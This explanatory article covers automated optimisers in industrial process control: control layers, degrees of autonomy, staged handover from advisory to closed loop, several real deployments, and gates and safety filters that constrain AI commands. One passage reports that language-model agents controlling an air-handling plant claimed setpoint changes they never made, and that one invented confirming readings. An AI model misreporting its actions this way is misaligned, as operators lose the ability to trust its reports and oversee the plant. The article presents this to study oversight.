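# Closed-loop industrial control by automated systems: limits, supervision, reversion and measured effects

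## How an industrial plant is controlled and where an optimiser acts

Industrial process control keeps a plant's temperatures, pressures, flows and levels near chosen values while the weather, raw materials and demand for the product change. Refineries, chemical works, power stations and the cooling systems of large buildings all depend on it. Simple automatic controllers have made most of the moment-to-moment adjustments since the 1930s. Choosing the target values is a slower job, and newer software is taking on more of it. An *optimiser* is an automated system that recommends target values or writes them directly into the controls. Some optimisers calculate these values from a model of the plant, others have learned from data or simulation, and a few are language models.

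### One valve and one thermometer

A chemical reactor that gives off heat can be cooled by water running through a jacket around it, with a valve controlling the flow. A thermometer sends its reading to a controller, which compares it with a target, say 80 °C, and adjusts the valve. The temperature responds, the thermometer registers the change, and the cycle repeats. This is a feedback loop, and the target is its *setpoint*. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, lists the parts of any such loop as a sensor, a controller and an actuator, which is the part that moves, such as a valve, switch or motor.

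Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, teaches his students that control means using the available inputs, here the valve, to counteract disturbances, which are influences that nobody in the plant can choose. If the cooling water always arrived at the same temperature and the reaction always gave off the same heat, an operator could set the valve once and leave it.

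### From the instruments up

In the first large continuous plants, around 1920, one operator looked after each valve, which soon became impractical. A large plant today has hundreds of control loops or more, which engineers arrange in layers.

The lowest level consists of instruments that measure the process, such as thermometers and flow meters, and the valves, pumps and fans that act on it. The *regulatory loops* run directly above them. Each loop is a fast, simple controller that holds one measurement at its setpoint, and together they stop the process from drifting in the short run. They run on the *distributed control system* (DCS), the plant's main control computers. It is "distributed" because engineers split the work among many local controllers, which, as NIST notes, limits the damage from a single fault. The DCS also drives the operators' screens, where they can read the measurements,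 change a setpoint, or take a loop out of automatic and move the valve manually.

Setpoints often come from another control loop. For example, instead of moving the valve directly, the reactor's temperature controller can write the setpoint of a faster loop that controls the flow of cooling water. At higher levels, setpoints are chosen on economic grounds, such as which reactor temperature is best given today's prices for feed, product and energy. In a textbook plant, a separate program makes this choice and sends the result to the controllers below. Skogestad observes that industry usually has no such layer, so people make the economic decisions themselves or engineers build some of them into the lower-level controls.

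Setpoints matter because the best operating point tends to lie at a limit. Suppose the reactor must stay below 85 °C and makes more product the hotter it runs. If its temperature swings by 4 °C either way, the highest safe setpoint is just under 81 °C. Cutting the swings to 1 °C earns almost nothing by itself, but it allows a more profitable setpoint of nearly 84 °C. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, trace this argument to Richalet and colleagues in the 1970s and treat it as the basic economic case for the more elaborate controllers described below.

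In the typical plant that Qin and Badgwell describe, the regulatory loops act every second, the layer that coordinates them every minute, an optimiser for one unit every hour, and an optimiser for the whole plant every day. This separation is deliberate, and Skogestad gives a rule of thumb that each layer should be between 4 and 10 times slower than the one below. A simple loop covers about 63% of the distance to a new setpoint after one time constant (the standard measure of its speed) and about 98% after four, so at a ratio of 4 the lower loop has nearly settled before the next setpoint arrives. At a ratio of 3 or less, the layers start to interfere with each other and the plant can oscillate, even if each controller works well alone.

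Alarms do not come at fixed intervals. An alarm signals to an operator that something has crossed a limit and needs attention, and alarms are less useful when there are many of them. The guideline from the industry body EEMUA allows each operator at most one every 10 minutes in steady running. Plants can far exceed this. Romania's Petromidia refinery had more than 2 million alarms a month before a clean-up cut the figure to below 50,000, according to the software vendor's account in Oil & Gas Journal, *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery*. The vendor says the new rate is within the guideline. One alarm every 10 minutes is about 4,300 a month, so a total close to 50,000 would meet the guideline only if about a dozen operators shared the alarms evenly.

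The last piece is the *safety instrumented system*, which protects the plant rather than improving production. It has its own sensors, logic and valves and is often fully independent of the DCS. When a measurement crosses a hazard limit that engineers set in advance, the system must bring the plant to a safe state before the hazard can develop, for instance by cutting off the reactor's feed.

### Three ways to choose an action

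The *proportional-integral-derivative* (PID) controller, the standard choice for regulatory loops, works only from the error, the gap between measurement and setpoint. It adds up three responses:

u = K × ( e + (1/Ti) × ∫ e dt + Td × de/dt )

Here u is the signal to the valve, e is the error (for the reactor, the number of degrees too hot), and K, Ti and Td are numbers that an engineer tunes. Suppose K is 5 percentage points of valve opening per degree, Ti is 4 minutes and Td is half a minute. If the reactor is 2 °C too hot, the proportional term opens the valve by 10 points. If the reaction has permanently begun to give off more heat, the valve must stay further open, but the proportional term supplies extra opening only while an error remains. The integral term therefore keeps adding to the opening, by another 10 points for every 4 minutes that the error stays at 2 °C. The derivative term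 responds to the trend, adding 2.5 points while the temperature is climbing by 1 °C a minute. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no model of the reactor. The first general-purpose version went on sale in 1939.

*Model predictive control* (MPC) starts from a model, which in industry engineers have usually fitted to tests on the plant itself. At each step the program reads the current measurements and searches for the sequence of future moves that minimises the predicted distance from the setpoints and, in many versions, the size of the moves. It sends only the first move to the plant, then repeats the search at the next step with fresh measurements. The method can coordinate many valves and measurements together, and it can steer the plant away from a limit before the plant reaches it. Every product that Qin and Badgwell surveyed let engineers put hard bounds on the moves and on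 how fast they change. Bounds on results, such as the reactor's temperature, were mostly soft: the program could break them at a penalty, because a large disturbance can make a hard bound impossible to satisfy.

A *learned policy* is a function that maps the state of the plant to an action. Engineers usually obtain one by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a running score. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy reactor that has only a handful of possible temperatures and concentrations. From a medium temperature, a high flow of coolant brings the reactor to a low temperature with 90% probability and leaves it where it was with 10%. Each step carries a penalty for energy use or for distance from the target. The training program repeatedly tries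 actions, often in a simulator, until it has a rule that gives, for every state, an action with a low expected total penalty over time. MPC repeats its search at every step, whereas a trained policy only evaluates the function, because most of the computation was done during training.

Bloor and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself ensure that a process settles at its setpoint or stays stable. They add that the usual way of imposing limits satisfies those limits only in expectation, which they consider insufficient for most engineering systems. A temperature limit that holds on average can still be exceeded at times.

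### Optimisers old and new

Automated systems were writing setpoints long before any were trained on data. Engineers at Shell Oil first applied their version of MPC in 1973, and Richalet's group described its own in 1976, with applications including a refinery column, a power-station steam generator and a PVC plant. By the end of the 1980s the method was common in refining and petrochemicals, though it spread more slowly elsewhere. Qin and Badgwell surveyed the vendors in 1999 and counted more than 4,600 applications, and 67% of those they could classify were in refining. The total is a rough guide to scale, because each vendor decided what counted as one application and much of the in-house work by operating companies was left out. One controller on an olefins plant handled 603 outputs with 283 inputs. No operator could approve moves on 283 inputs every minute, so the controller's setpoints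 go straight to the regulatory loops, which engineers call closed-loop mode.

So a learned optimiser is novel because of where it can work, not because it moves the plant by itself. MPC needs a model that is accurate enough to trust and quick enough to solve between one step and the next, and for some processes the available models are neither. According to *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023), a learned model can either supply the setpoints that an economic optimiser would have calculated or replace the predictive controller itself.

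Both uses have reached production. At its sites in Marl and Antwerp, the German chemical company Evonik uses learned models that recommend operating conditions within seconds (Chemical Processing, *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*). It built the models from more than a million simulations run in advance. Operators still review each recommendation before changing anything (advisory mode), while the company develops automatic transfer to the control system. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several reinforcement-learning agents from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa directly control the removal of acid gases (Yokogawa, 2025). Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, then connected them to its existing control system in a way that kept the plant's safety functions. It reported initial reductions of 10 to 15% in the use of steam and of amine, the chemical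 that absorbs the gases, with a detailed evaluation still under way.

A language model can take a description of the plant's condition and return new targets with reasons in words, without training on that particular plant. How good the targets are depends heavily on the task. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a language model wrote setpoints every five minutes for a simulated distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points, while the controls underneath stayed unchanged. When the column had to reach new targets away from normal operation, the model's accumulated error was at most 0.36 times that of a carefully tuned linear MPC. When the column had to hold steady against disturbances, the model's error was about ten times larger than the MPC's. A language model from a second family also failed at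 disturbances. These results come from one simulated column, and stronger models may do better, but the difference makes sense because MPC and PID are built to hold a plant steady, which leaves little for a new plan to add.

Plants have mostly kept language models further from the equipment than that. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, uses a common scheme that numbers a company's systems from level 0, the field devices, to level 5, the business networks. It puts machine-learning techniques such as predictive models typically at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. Vendors are now working on agents for the plant floor. In October 2026 Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced a joint project on agents that would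 "recommend or initiate corrective actions", with plant personnel keeping control of critical decisions (Chemical Processing, *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*).

### An invented cooling plant

The example here is an invented cooling plant, because real plants are complicated and their owners rarely publish the numbers. It sends chilled water to equipment that must not overheat. The supply water is normally at 7 °C and must not exceed 10 °C. With the chillers (the refrigeration machines) off, the water warms by at most 0.1 °C a minute, so it takes at least 30 minutes to rise from 7 °C to the limit. The chillers need 6 minutes to restore cooling.

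Every 5 minutes, an optimiser chooses the setpoint for this plant's supply water, and regulatory loops on the chillers keep the water at that temperature. The optimiser can choose any setpoint from 6 to 8.5 °C but can change it by at most 0.5 °C at a time. A higher setpoint reduces the chillers' electricity use, and on a mild night 8.5 °C may be cold enough. Raising the setpoint from 7 to 8.5 °C takes three moves, with at least 10 minutes between the first and the last. Once the water has warmed to 8.5 °C, the 30-minute margin has shrunk to 15 minutes.

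Even a plant this simple raises several questions. What may the optimiser do, and what keeps it within the limits of 6 and 8.5? If nobody approves the steps, who is watching between them? What controls the chillers when somebody switches the optimiser off, or when it fails? What should happen if the latest temperature reading is ten minutes old or missing? If the electricity bill falls, how can anyone tell whether the optimiser or a cool month caused it?

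## From recommendation to direct control

Suppose the optimiser in the invented cooling plant calculates that the supply water should rise from 7 to 7.5 °C. Engineers have to decide whether a person sees that number before the chillers act on it, and what happens if that person is busy. Several learned optimisers that now run real equipment by themselves could at first only make suggestions.

### Four degrees of automated control

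In advisory mode, the new value appears on a screen, and an operator who agrees with it types it into the DCS. When each action needs approval, the optimiser prepares the change and sends it once the operator clicks to accept. In a closed loop with a veto, the change takes effect after a short delay, say 2 minutes, unless the operator blocks it. In a closed loop supervised by exception, the change takes effect at once, and the system alerts the operator only under conditions that engineers defined beforehand, such as supply water above 9 °C.

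The invented plant's optimiser chooses a setpoint every 5 minutes, or 288 times a day, so the choice between these arrangements greatly affects the operator's work.

| Degree | Who makes the change | If nobody responds | Operator's routine work per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The operator | The old setpoint stays | Up to 288 judgements and 288 entries |
| Approval of each action | The optimiser, after a click | The old setpoint stays | 288 judgements |
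| Closed loop with a veto | The optimiser, after a delay | The change goes ahead | 288 notices to check in time |
| Closed loop, supervised by exception | The optimiser, at once | The change goes ahead | Only the exceptions |

The third column matters most. Under the first two arrangements, an operator who ignores the screen for an hour while dealing with a leaking pump leaves the plant on its old setpoint, which wastes some electricity. Under a veto, the same operator has in effect agreed to 12 changes. A veto that nobody has time to use gives less protection than supervision by exception, which at least alerts the operator.

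*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed a longer scale, with ten levels, for remotely operated underwater vehicles. Approval of each action is level 5 and the veto is level 6. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without asking. At level 7 it always informs people afterwards, at level 8 only if they ask, and at level 9 only if it chooses to. At level 10 it ignores them. Supervision by exception could be level 7, 8 or 9, so it matters who wrote the condition for an alert. If engineers fixed it in advance, the optimiser cannot decide what to report.

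Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can be automated to a different level. On this view, an advisory optimiser has already taken over most of the first three. Closing the loop automates only the last, but it usually also removes the operator's check on the choice. These scales describe who does what better than they predict how people behave. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that such models may not describe operators well in complex systems.

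Autonomy scales for whole companies are less useful here. The consultancy ARC uses a scale from 0 to 5, and 400 executives in energy and chemicals rated their organisations 3.52 on average, according to Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*. A plant could score well because hundreds of its regulatory loops run unattended, even if its operators still type in every recommendation for the only column with a learned optimiser.

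### The ENEOS Materials column

One of the best-described moves through these degrees took place in Yokkaichi, Japan, on a distillation column that belonged to JSR until April 2022 and now belongs to the synthetic-rubber maker ENEOS Materials. The column separates butadiene from hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. It is heated partly by waste heat and partly by steam, which costs money. Operators wanted to use as much waste heat as possible while keeping the column's liquid level steady, because fluctuations harm the product. Rain or snow could suddenly upset this balance.

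Neither the regulatory loops nor the plant's more advanced control had managed this, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. The company's Yoshiro Sakura told a Yokogawa user conference in 2026 that the team had deliberately looked for such a task and did not want to replace controls that already worked. Control Global reported the talk in *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which was sponsored by Yokogawa, the system's supplier.

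The project began in August 2020. Yokogawa built a simulator of the column and trained its reinforcement-learning algorithm, FKDPP, on it. Engineers then compared the trained model's choices with live data and past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. Yokogawa (2022) reported that they also checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with the instructions. If the model's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, the team trained it further. For the next six months, operators reviewed the recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS.

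On 17 January 2022 the team closed the loop by letting the optimiser write the valve settings directly. This is one layer lower than in the invented cooling plant, where regulatory loops move the equipment. Yokogawa's claim to a world first depends on this direct control, because its own survey covered AI that directly changes such settings in chemical plants. The run lasted 35 days (840 hours) without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. At their old pace, operators would have made 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. Rule-based limits constrained the optimiser, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch back to conventional control.

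After a maintenance shutdown, the optimiser ran for most of another year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. By the time of Sakura's talk, it had been in routine use for more than four years, and Sakura said there had been no model-related problems.

The best-known result is a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control, which Yokogawa (2023) announced jointly with ENEOS Materials. According to a footnote, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be less than the column's total steam use. The figure comes only from the vendor and its customer, who give the percentage without the underlying steam readings.

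*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) offers a reasonable test for cases like this. Evidence of a production deployment should document what the learner controlled, how it reached production, what guardrails and fallbacks it had, and how its effect was measured. Few cases pass, because many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or replays of old data. For the Yokkaichi column, the public record documents control and the route to production well, and guardrails and fallbacks adequately, but it contains little more than that footnote on measured effect.

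It is also unclear whether the same model ran throughout. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa presented it as a strength that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during the shutdown. Its customer story, *"A world's first" is now routine*, describes a new and more stable version that started in April 2022. If the customer story is right, the 35-day test used an earlier version than the one behind the longer record.

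### Why Google stopped relying on recommendations

Google took the same step for its data centres. In 2016 it and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings. Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the system's successor was controlling the cooling directly. Operators had learned from the recommendations, for example that spreading the cooling load over more equipment saved energy, but carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

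In the invented plant, an operator who has time to deal with the optimiser once an hour carries out at most 24 of its 288 daily recommendations. The other 264 lapse, and the plant runs on settings that may be an hour out of date. So advisory mode can slow down a fast optimiser, and the savings achieved in that mode may be a poor measure of what the optimiser could do.

The operators wanted the loop closed for labour reasons, which are not evidence that closing it was safe. Google seems to have treated safety as a separate question. It confined the new system to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range later. It also added several safety mechanisms, including a local check on every action.

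### Larger plants and language models

The Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia is a larger and more recent deployment of Yokogawa's algorithm. Aramco and Yokogawa introduced agents to control acid gas removal there section by section, in three phases, until the agents covered the core of the process. Engineer Live's *AI agency* describes the same stepwise rollout. Besides the initial savings of 10 to 15% in amine and steam, Yokogawa reported about 5% less electricity use and far fewer manual interventions, even as outdoor conditions changed. The company did not say what it compared these preliminary figures with, or mention a long period in which operators entered the recommendations, as they had at Yokkaichi.

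Another project in Japan handed over control for a limited period first, then continuously. ENEOS, which bought the Yokkaichi business from JSR, developed a separate system with the AI company Preferred Networks for its Kawasaki refinery. The system's first autonomous run on a butadiene extraction unit lasted two days, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021). Continuous operation there began in January 2023. The system now also runs a crude-oil distillation unit with 24 main factors to control and as many as 930 sensors, according to ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

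Most of the industrial announcements of late 2026 stop short of direct control. Evonik's operators still review each recommendation. The platform that Honeywell plans for the Dangote refinery in Nigeria will help engineers find bottlenecks and evaluate adjustments, according to Chemical Processing's *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery*. Honeywell's demonstration at a Borouge plant in Abu Dhabi in June 2026 went further by including automated decisions, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes only potential benefits. Production use of AI agents in general remains limited and is more about coordinating work than controlling machines, according to TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment*.

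Language models have nevertheless controlled real equipment in research. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a September survey, lists greenhouse experiments in which versions of GPT-4o regulated the climate around live plants. In October, *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) reported a more detailed test, in which language-model agents had write access to an air-handling plant in South Korea that several research groups use daily. The agents had to move either the humidity or the temperature of a test chamber into a target band. They were given the goal, but had to work out which setpoint they could change, and by how much, from the refusals of a separate checking program. A script prompted them every ten minutes, and no person approved their commands.

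The agents reached the band in 12 of 14 runs. All eight humidity runs succeeded, taking 15 to 21 minutes from the first accepted command. Four of the six temperature runs succeeded after about an hour. The other two started from an unusually warm chamber, so they are weak evidence about what the agents can do. The checking program rejected 25 of the 61 commands it received, 15 of them because the agent had chosen a setpoint not allowed in that run. In at least four runs, the agents reported changes they had not made. In one of these, an agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five setpoint changes and inventing readings to confirm four of them.

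The runs were short, had modest targets and took place at a single plant. They show that a language model can do a slow control job when something else checks its commands, but that its own account is not a usable record of what it did.

### The argument for staged handover

Evonik and Siemens intend to activate new functions "in observe/advisory modes, then graduating to closed-loop actions" within safety limits, according to Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?*. The argument for this popular sequence assumes that an optimiser that gives good advice will also control well, that operators' rejections of advice will reveal the optimiser's faults before they can do harm, and that operators who watch it work will have justified trust in it by the time the loop closes. Each assumption is partly true but can fail.

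Good results in advisory mode plausibly predict good results under direct control, because the software produces the same numbers whether or not a person types them in. The Yokkaichi case supports this. Operators accepted the software's advice for six months, and direct control then ran for 840 hours without problems. But it is one success, and companies have little reason to announce projects that looked good in advisory mode and then went badly.

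In advisory mode, only the optimiser's recommendations that operators accept take effect. Suppose operators in the hypothetical plant accept 95% of recommendations. Once the loop closes, the remaining 5%, about 14 a day, also take effect. Nobody knows what they will do, because the plant has never run on them.

Errors can also build on each other. Suppose that every 5 minutes an optimiser raises the setpoint by 0.5 °C if the equipment is cool enough and lowers it by 0.5 °C if it is too warm. The equipment is cool enough with water at 7.5 °C or below, but takes 15 minutes to respond to a new setpoint. Starting from 7 °C, the optimiser raises the setpoint to 7.5, 8 and then 8.5 °C within 10 minutes, because the equipment still reflects the 7 °C water. At 15 minutes the rule would raise it again, but 8.5 °C is the optimiser's upper limit. At 20 minutes the equipment becomes too warm, and the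 optimiser starts lowering the setpoint. Because of the same delay, it overshoots to 6.5 °C. From then on the setpoint repeats a 45-minute cycle of 8, 7.5, 7, 6.5, 7, 7.5, 8, 8.5 and 8.5 °C. Every move that takes effect is within the plant's limits, and each looks sensible to someone reading the current temperature.

If an operator enters each of the optimiser's changes and waits 15 minutes to see its effect before considering the next, the setpoint keeps alternating between 7.5 and 8 °C. The operator would probably find the optimiser fussy but harmless. The slower pace hides the fault even though the operator rejects no bad advice.

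A simulator should reveal this because it also closes the loop, but only if its delay is correct. If the delay were 5 minutes instead of 15, the same rule would alternate between 7.5 and 8 °C in the simulator too. The simulator's results would then match those from the advisory period, but neither would show how the plant behaves in closed loop.

Joo and Kim's agents showed a fault that advisory mode cannot expose, because it could matter only once the model had to make setpoint changes itself. In read-only tests replayed from the plant's records, the largest open-weight model avoided the main misjudgement in about 98% of trials when it had a written description of the plant. In the live runs, the same model sometimes reported setpoint changes it had never made.

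Operators' rejections are useful when the operators know something that the optimiser does not, such as that a pump is due for repair. But they are an unreliable test of the optimiser, because operators miss faults that are spread over many reasonable steps, like the swing above, and object to moves that are merely unfamiliar. During the 35 days at Yokkaichi, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of. The run continued, and the product stayed within specification. In advisory mode, the operators might well have refused some of those moves.

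The staff at Yokkaichi say they have learned from moves that no human would have tried, but an optimiser that must first satisfy veteran operators will tend to drift towards what those operators already do. When operators reject a move, nobody finds out what it would have done. Teams can recover some of that information by recording the reason for each refusal and trying the refused move in the simulator.

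There is good evidence that operators' trust grows with exposure, though this doesn't show that the trust is warranted. Operators at Yokkaichi were nervous at first and became comfortable, and staff there have put the model's reliability at 100%, a figure no track record can justify. If takeovers were needed at random, once every 12 days on average, a run of 35 days without one would still happen about 1 time in 20. The longer record is much stronger evidence. By the same calculation, four years without a failure make a rate higher than about one failure in 16 months unlikely. But the calculation assumes that the model and the plant stayed the same, and that the future will resemble the past. Trust built during normal operation may be least reliable in unusual conditions, when operators may also be out of practice at running the column themselves.

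### What a limited closed-loop trial adds

Moving to direct control in stages is still justified despite these objections, but they change the purpose of each stage. An advisory period can show, at little risk, whether measurements reach the optimiser correctly and whether its suggestions make sense on a real plant. Only closed-loop operation shows how the optimiser responds to the results of its own actions, including those that operators would have refused.

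The deployments above limited their first trials in different ways. Kawasaki began with two days, Google with a narrow range of settings, and Fadhili with one section at a time. Each limit also restricts what a trial can show. An afternoon would be enough to reveal the swing in the invented plant, but finding a problem that appears only in hot weather would take a summer. For the same reason, the 35 winter days at Yokkaichi were weaker evidence than the year that followed.

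*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) examines an industrial energy system in which the learned controller resumed after each fallback intervention, once the temperature had returned to the permitted range, and the evaluation continued through the interruption. That is realistic, but the average over such a run can look good even if the fallback did some of the difficult work. A report should therefore give the number of interventions and their causes alongside the average. The Yokkaichi result of zero takeovers in 840 hours is informative partly because it includes that number.

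Statistical tests may eventually help to decide when a trial should start. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) presents a test that returns "deploy", "do not deploy" or an abstention for a trained controller. If the test abstains, the simpler control stays in charge. On a papermaking process and a standard chemical-plant benchmark, it reached a decision in 88.6% of cases, with a 4.4% rate of wrongly clearing a controller. The paper leaves guarantees for plants whose successive states depend on each other to future work. Errors compound in such plants, so for now a "deploy" result is a reason to begin a limited trial but cannot replace one.

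Widening the range or introducing a new version of the model requires another trial. The staff at Yokkaichi are already building a new version, which they hope will keep the column's level within 2% of its target. The current one keeps it within about 5%. If the new version does not work, they plan to go back to the current one.

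## Limits on what an optimiser may do

The separate program that checked the language models' commands at the South Korean air-handling plant is an example of a *gate*. A gate sits outside the optimiser and admits, alters or blocks each proposed action before it reaches the controls. It works the same way whether the optimiser is a predictive controller, a trained network or a language model, and retraining the optimiser does not loosen the gate's limits. The protection a gate gives depends on the kind of limit it enforces.

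### Four kinds of limit

In these formulas, a is the proposed setpoint, a₀ is the current setpoint, x stands for the latest measurements, and ŷ(h) is the water temperature that a model predicts for h minutes from now.

| Kind of limit | Formula | Example in the invented cooling plant | What the gate needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | a_min ≤ a ≤ a_max | 6 ≤ a ≤ 8.5 °C | The proposed setpoint |
| Size of each move | −d ≤ a − a₀ ≤ d | d = 0.5 °C | The proposed and current setpoints |
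| Condition on the plant's state | If c(x) is true, a must lie in a set A | If a chiller is out of service, a ≤ 7 °C | Correct measurements as well |
| Predicted consequence | ŷ(h) ≤ L for every h up to H | Water stays at or below 10 °C for 30 minutes | Correct measurements and a correct prediction |

A gate can guarantee a range or a maximum move, however the optimiser chooses its proposals, because it already has the numbers needed to check them. Every command from the optimiser must pass through the gate for this to work. If the invented plant's optimiser proposes 9 °C while the setpoint is 7 °C, the gate cuts the proposal to 8.5 °C to respect the range, then to 7.5 °C to respect the maximum move. The two limits never conflict, because leaving the setpoint unchanged satisfies both.

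However, the guarantee covers only the command, and the plant can still go wrong. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) points this out for a simulated chemical plant in which a reactor feeds a distillation column. An operator or an automated agent may set the reactor pressure between 2.5 and 3.4 bar. One of the simulated faults makes the pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. With a setpoint of 3 bar, which is within the permitted range, the regulatory loop then steers the true pressure towards 4.2 bar, and the plant's protection activates at 4 bar.

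Conditions on the plant's state are equally easy to compute, but they depend on the measurements. Joo and Kim's gate, for example, checks for recent manual changes to the plant before it lets the language model write anything. If the record of those changes is incomplete, the gate will admit commands that it should have blocked.

A limit on the predicted consequence comes closest to what engineers care about, because it applies to the water temperature and not the setpoint. It is also the hardest to guarantee, because the model of the plant and the assumptions about the weather, the load and the optimiser's later actions all have to be right. If engineers can show that the prediction is never wrong by more than 0.3 °C, they can test it against 9.7 °C instead of 10 °C and guarantee the limit as long as that error bound holds. If they know only how the errors are distributed, they can guarantee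 only a probability of staying within the limit. For a network trained on a few months of data, even that distribution is hard to establish, especially for actions that have rarely been tried at the plant.

### Safety filters

A plant can be within all its limits and still be unable to avoid breaking one. Suppose the chillers in the invented plant are off and the water is at 9.6 °C. The water can reach the 10 °C limit in 4 minutes, but the chillers need 6 minutes to restore cooling, so restarting them at once may be too late. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that actions that appear to break no limit can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

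The remedy is to keep the plant inside a smaller set of states. This set needs a property that *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) calls *control invariance*, meaning that from every state in the set, at least one permitted action keeps the plant in the set. When the invented plant's chillers are off, the set ends at 9.4 °C, because the water can warm by 0.6 °C during a restart. Running chillers can also trip without warning. If operators may take 10 minutes to notice and order a restart, the water can warm by up to 1.6 °C over 16 minutes, and the set ends at 8.4 °C. So the plant's upper limit of 8.5 °C is sound only if a person or another system reacts within 9 minutes.

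A *safety filter* is a gate built around such a set. It executes the admissible action that is closest to the proposed one:

a* = the value of a that minimises (a − a_proposed)², subject to the next state lying in S

Here S is the safe set. If the upper limit of S is 8.4 °C, a proposal of 8 °C passes unchanged and a proposal of 8.5 °C becomes 8.4 °C.

Finding the safe set S is the hard part. One method computes the largest possible safe set on a grid covering every state of the plant. With ten values per variable, a plant with two state variables needs 100 grid points. The plant that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated has 41 dynamic state variables, so it would need 10⁴¹ grid points.

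A *barrier function* avoids the grid. Engineers choose a function b(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. In a simple version, the filter admits an action only if

b(x_next) ≥ (1 − γ) × b(x)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Each step can therefore use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining margin. In the invented plant, let b be the number of degrees below 8.4 °C and let γ be one quarter. At 7 °C the margin is 1.4 °C, so the next step may use 0.35 °C of it, and the filter trims a proposed 7.5 °C to 7.35 °C. If the water follows the setpoint closely, later steps can take it to 7.61 °C and 7.81 °C. It keeps approaching 8.4 °C in ever smaller steps and never crosses it. Schoellig and colleagues note that a valid barrier function is generally difficult to construct for a nonlinear system, and that the set it certifies is usually smaller than the largest one possible.

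*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) proposes a *predictive safety filter*, which starts from a small set of states that engineers already trust, such as water at 7 °C with the chillers running. Before allowing an action, the filter searches for a plan that begins with it, stays within every limit and ends in the trusted set. If no such plan exists, the filter changes the action as little as needed to make one possible. If that also fails, it follows the rest of the last valid plan. When the model is uncertain, the filter tightens the limits along the plan to guarantee safety with a stated probability. The original demonstration was on a simulated pendulum, which is a much simpler system than a refinery.

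According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a filter also needs fresh estimates of the plant's state, corrective actions that the equipment can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. Without a fallback, a filter that cannot find an answer in time gives no protection.

Some correction layers are themselves learned. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, trained a network to estimate the cost of each action in a simulated polymerisation reactor, then used it to adjust a learned controller's proposed actions towards lower cost. The combination could outperform conventional control in the simulation. This method saves the work of writing a list of limits, but without one, nothing firmly rules an action out.

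### How BCOOLER handled 83 constraints

BCOOLER is a reinforcement-learning optimiser for the cooling plants of large buildings. DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane tried it at a university and a commercial complex. Every 5 minutes it chose 12 values together, including the water temperature for each chiller and the number of pumps to run. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how it dealt with 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements.

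1. BCOOLER generated possible values for each of the 12 decisions, most of them close to the current value and a few further away.
2. It combined them and discarded every combination that broke one of the 59 action constraints. Without these constraints, even a coarse search would have produced about 10 million combinations. With them, about 100,000 remained.
3. Ten neural networks predicted, for each remaining action, the energy use and the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 constrained measurements would reach in the next 15 minutes.
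4. BCOOLER discarded every action whose predictions came too close to a limit.
5. It usually executed the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases it tried an action that looked promising but uncertain, again only from those that had passed.

The test in step 4, for a measurement with an upper limit, was

μ + α × σ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, u is the limit and α was set to 1. Suppose the limit is 10 °C and the ten networks predict a peak of 9.2 °C on average. If their standard deviation is 0.5 °C, the total is 9.7 °C and the action passes. If it is 1 °C, the total is 10.2 °C and BCOOLER discards the action. The less the networks agree, the further an action has to stay from the limit.

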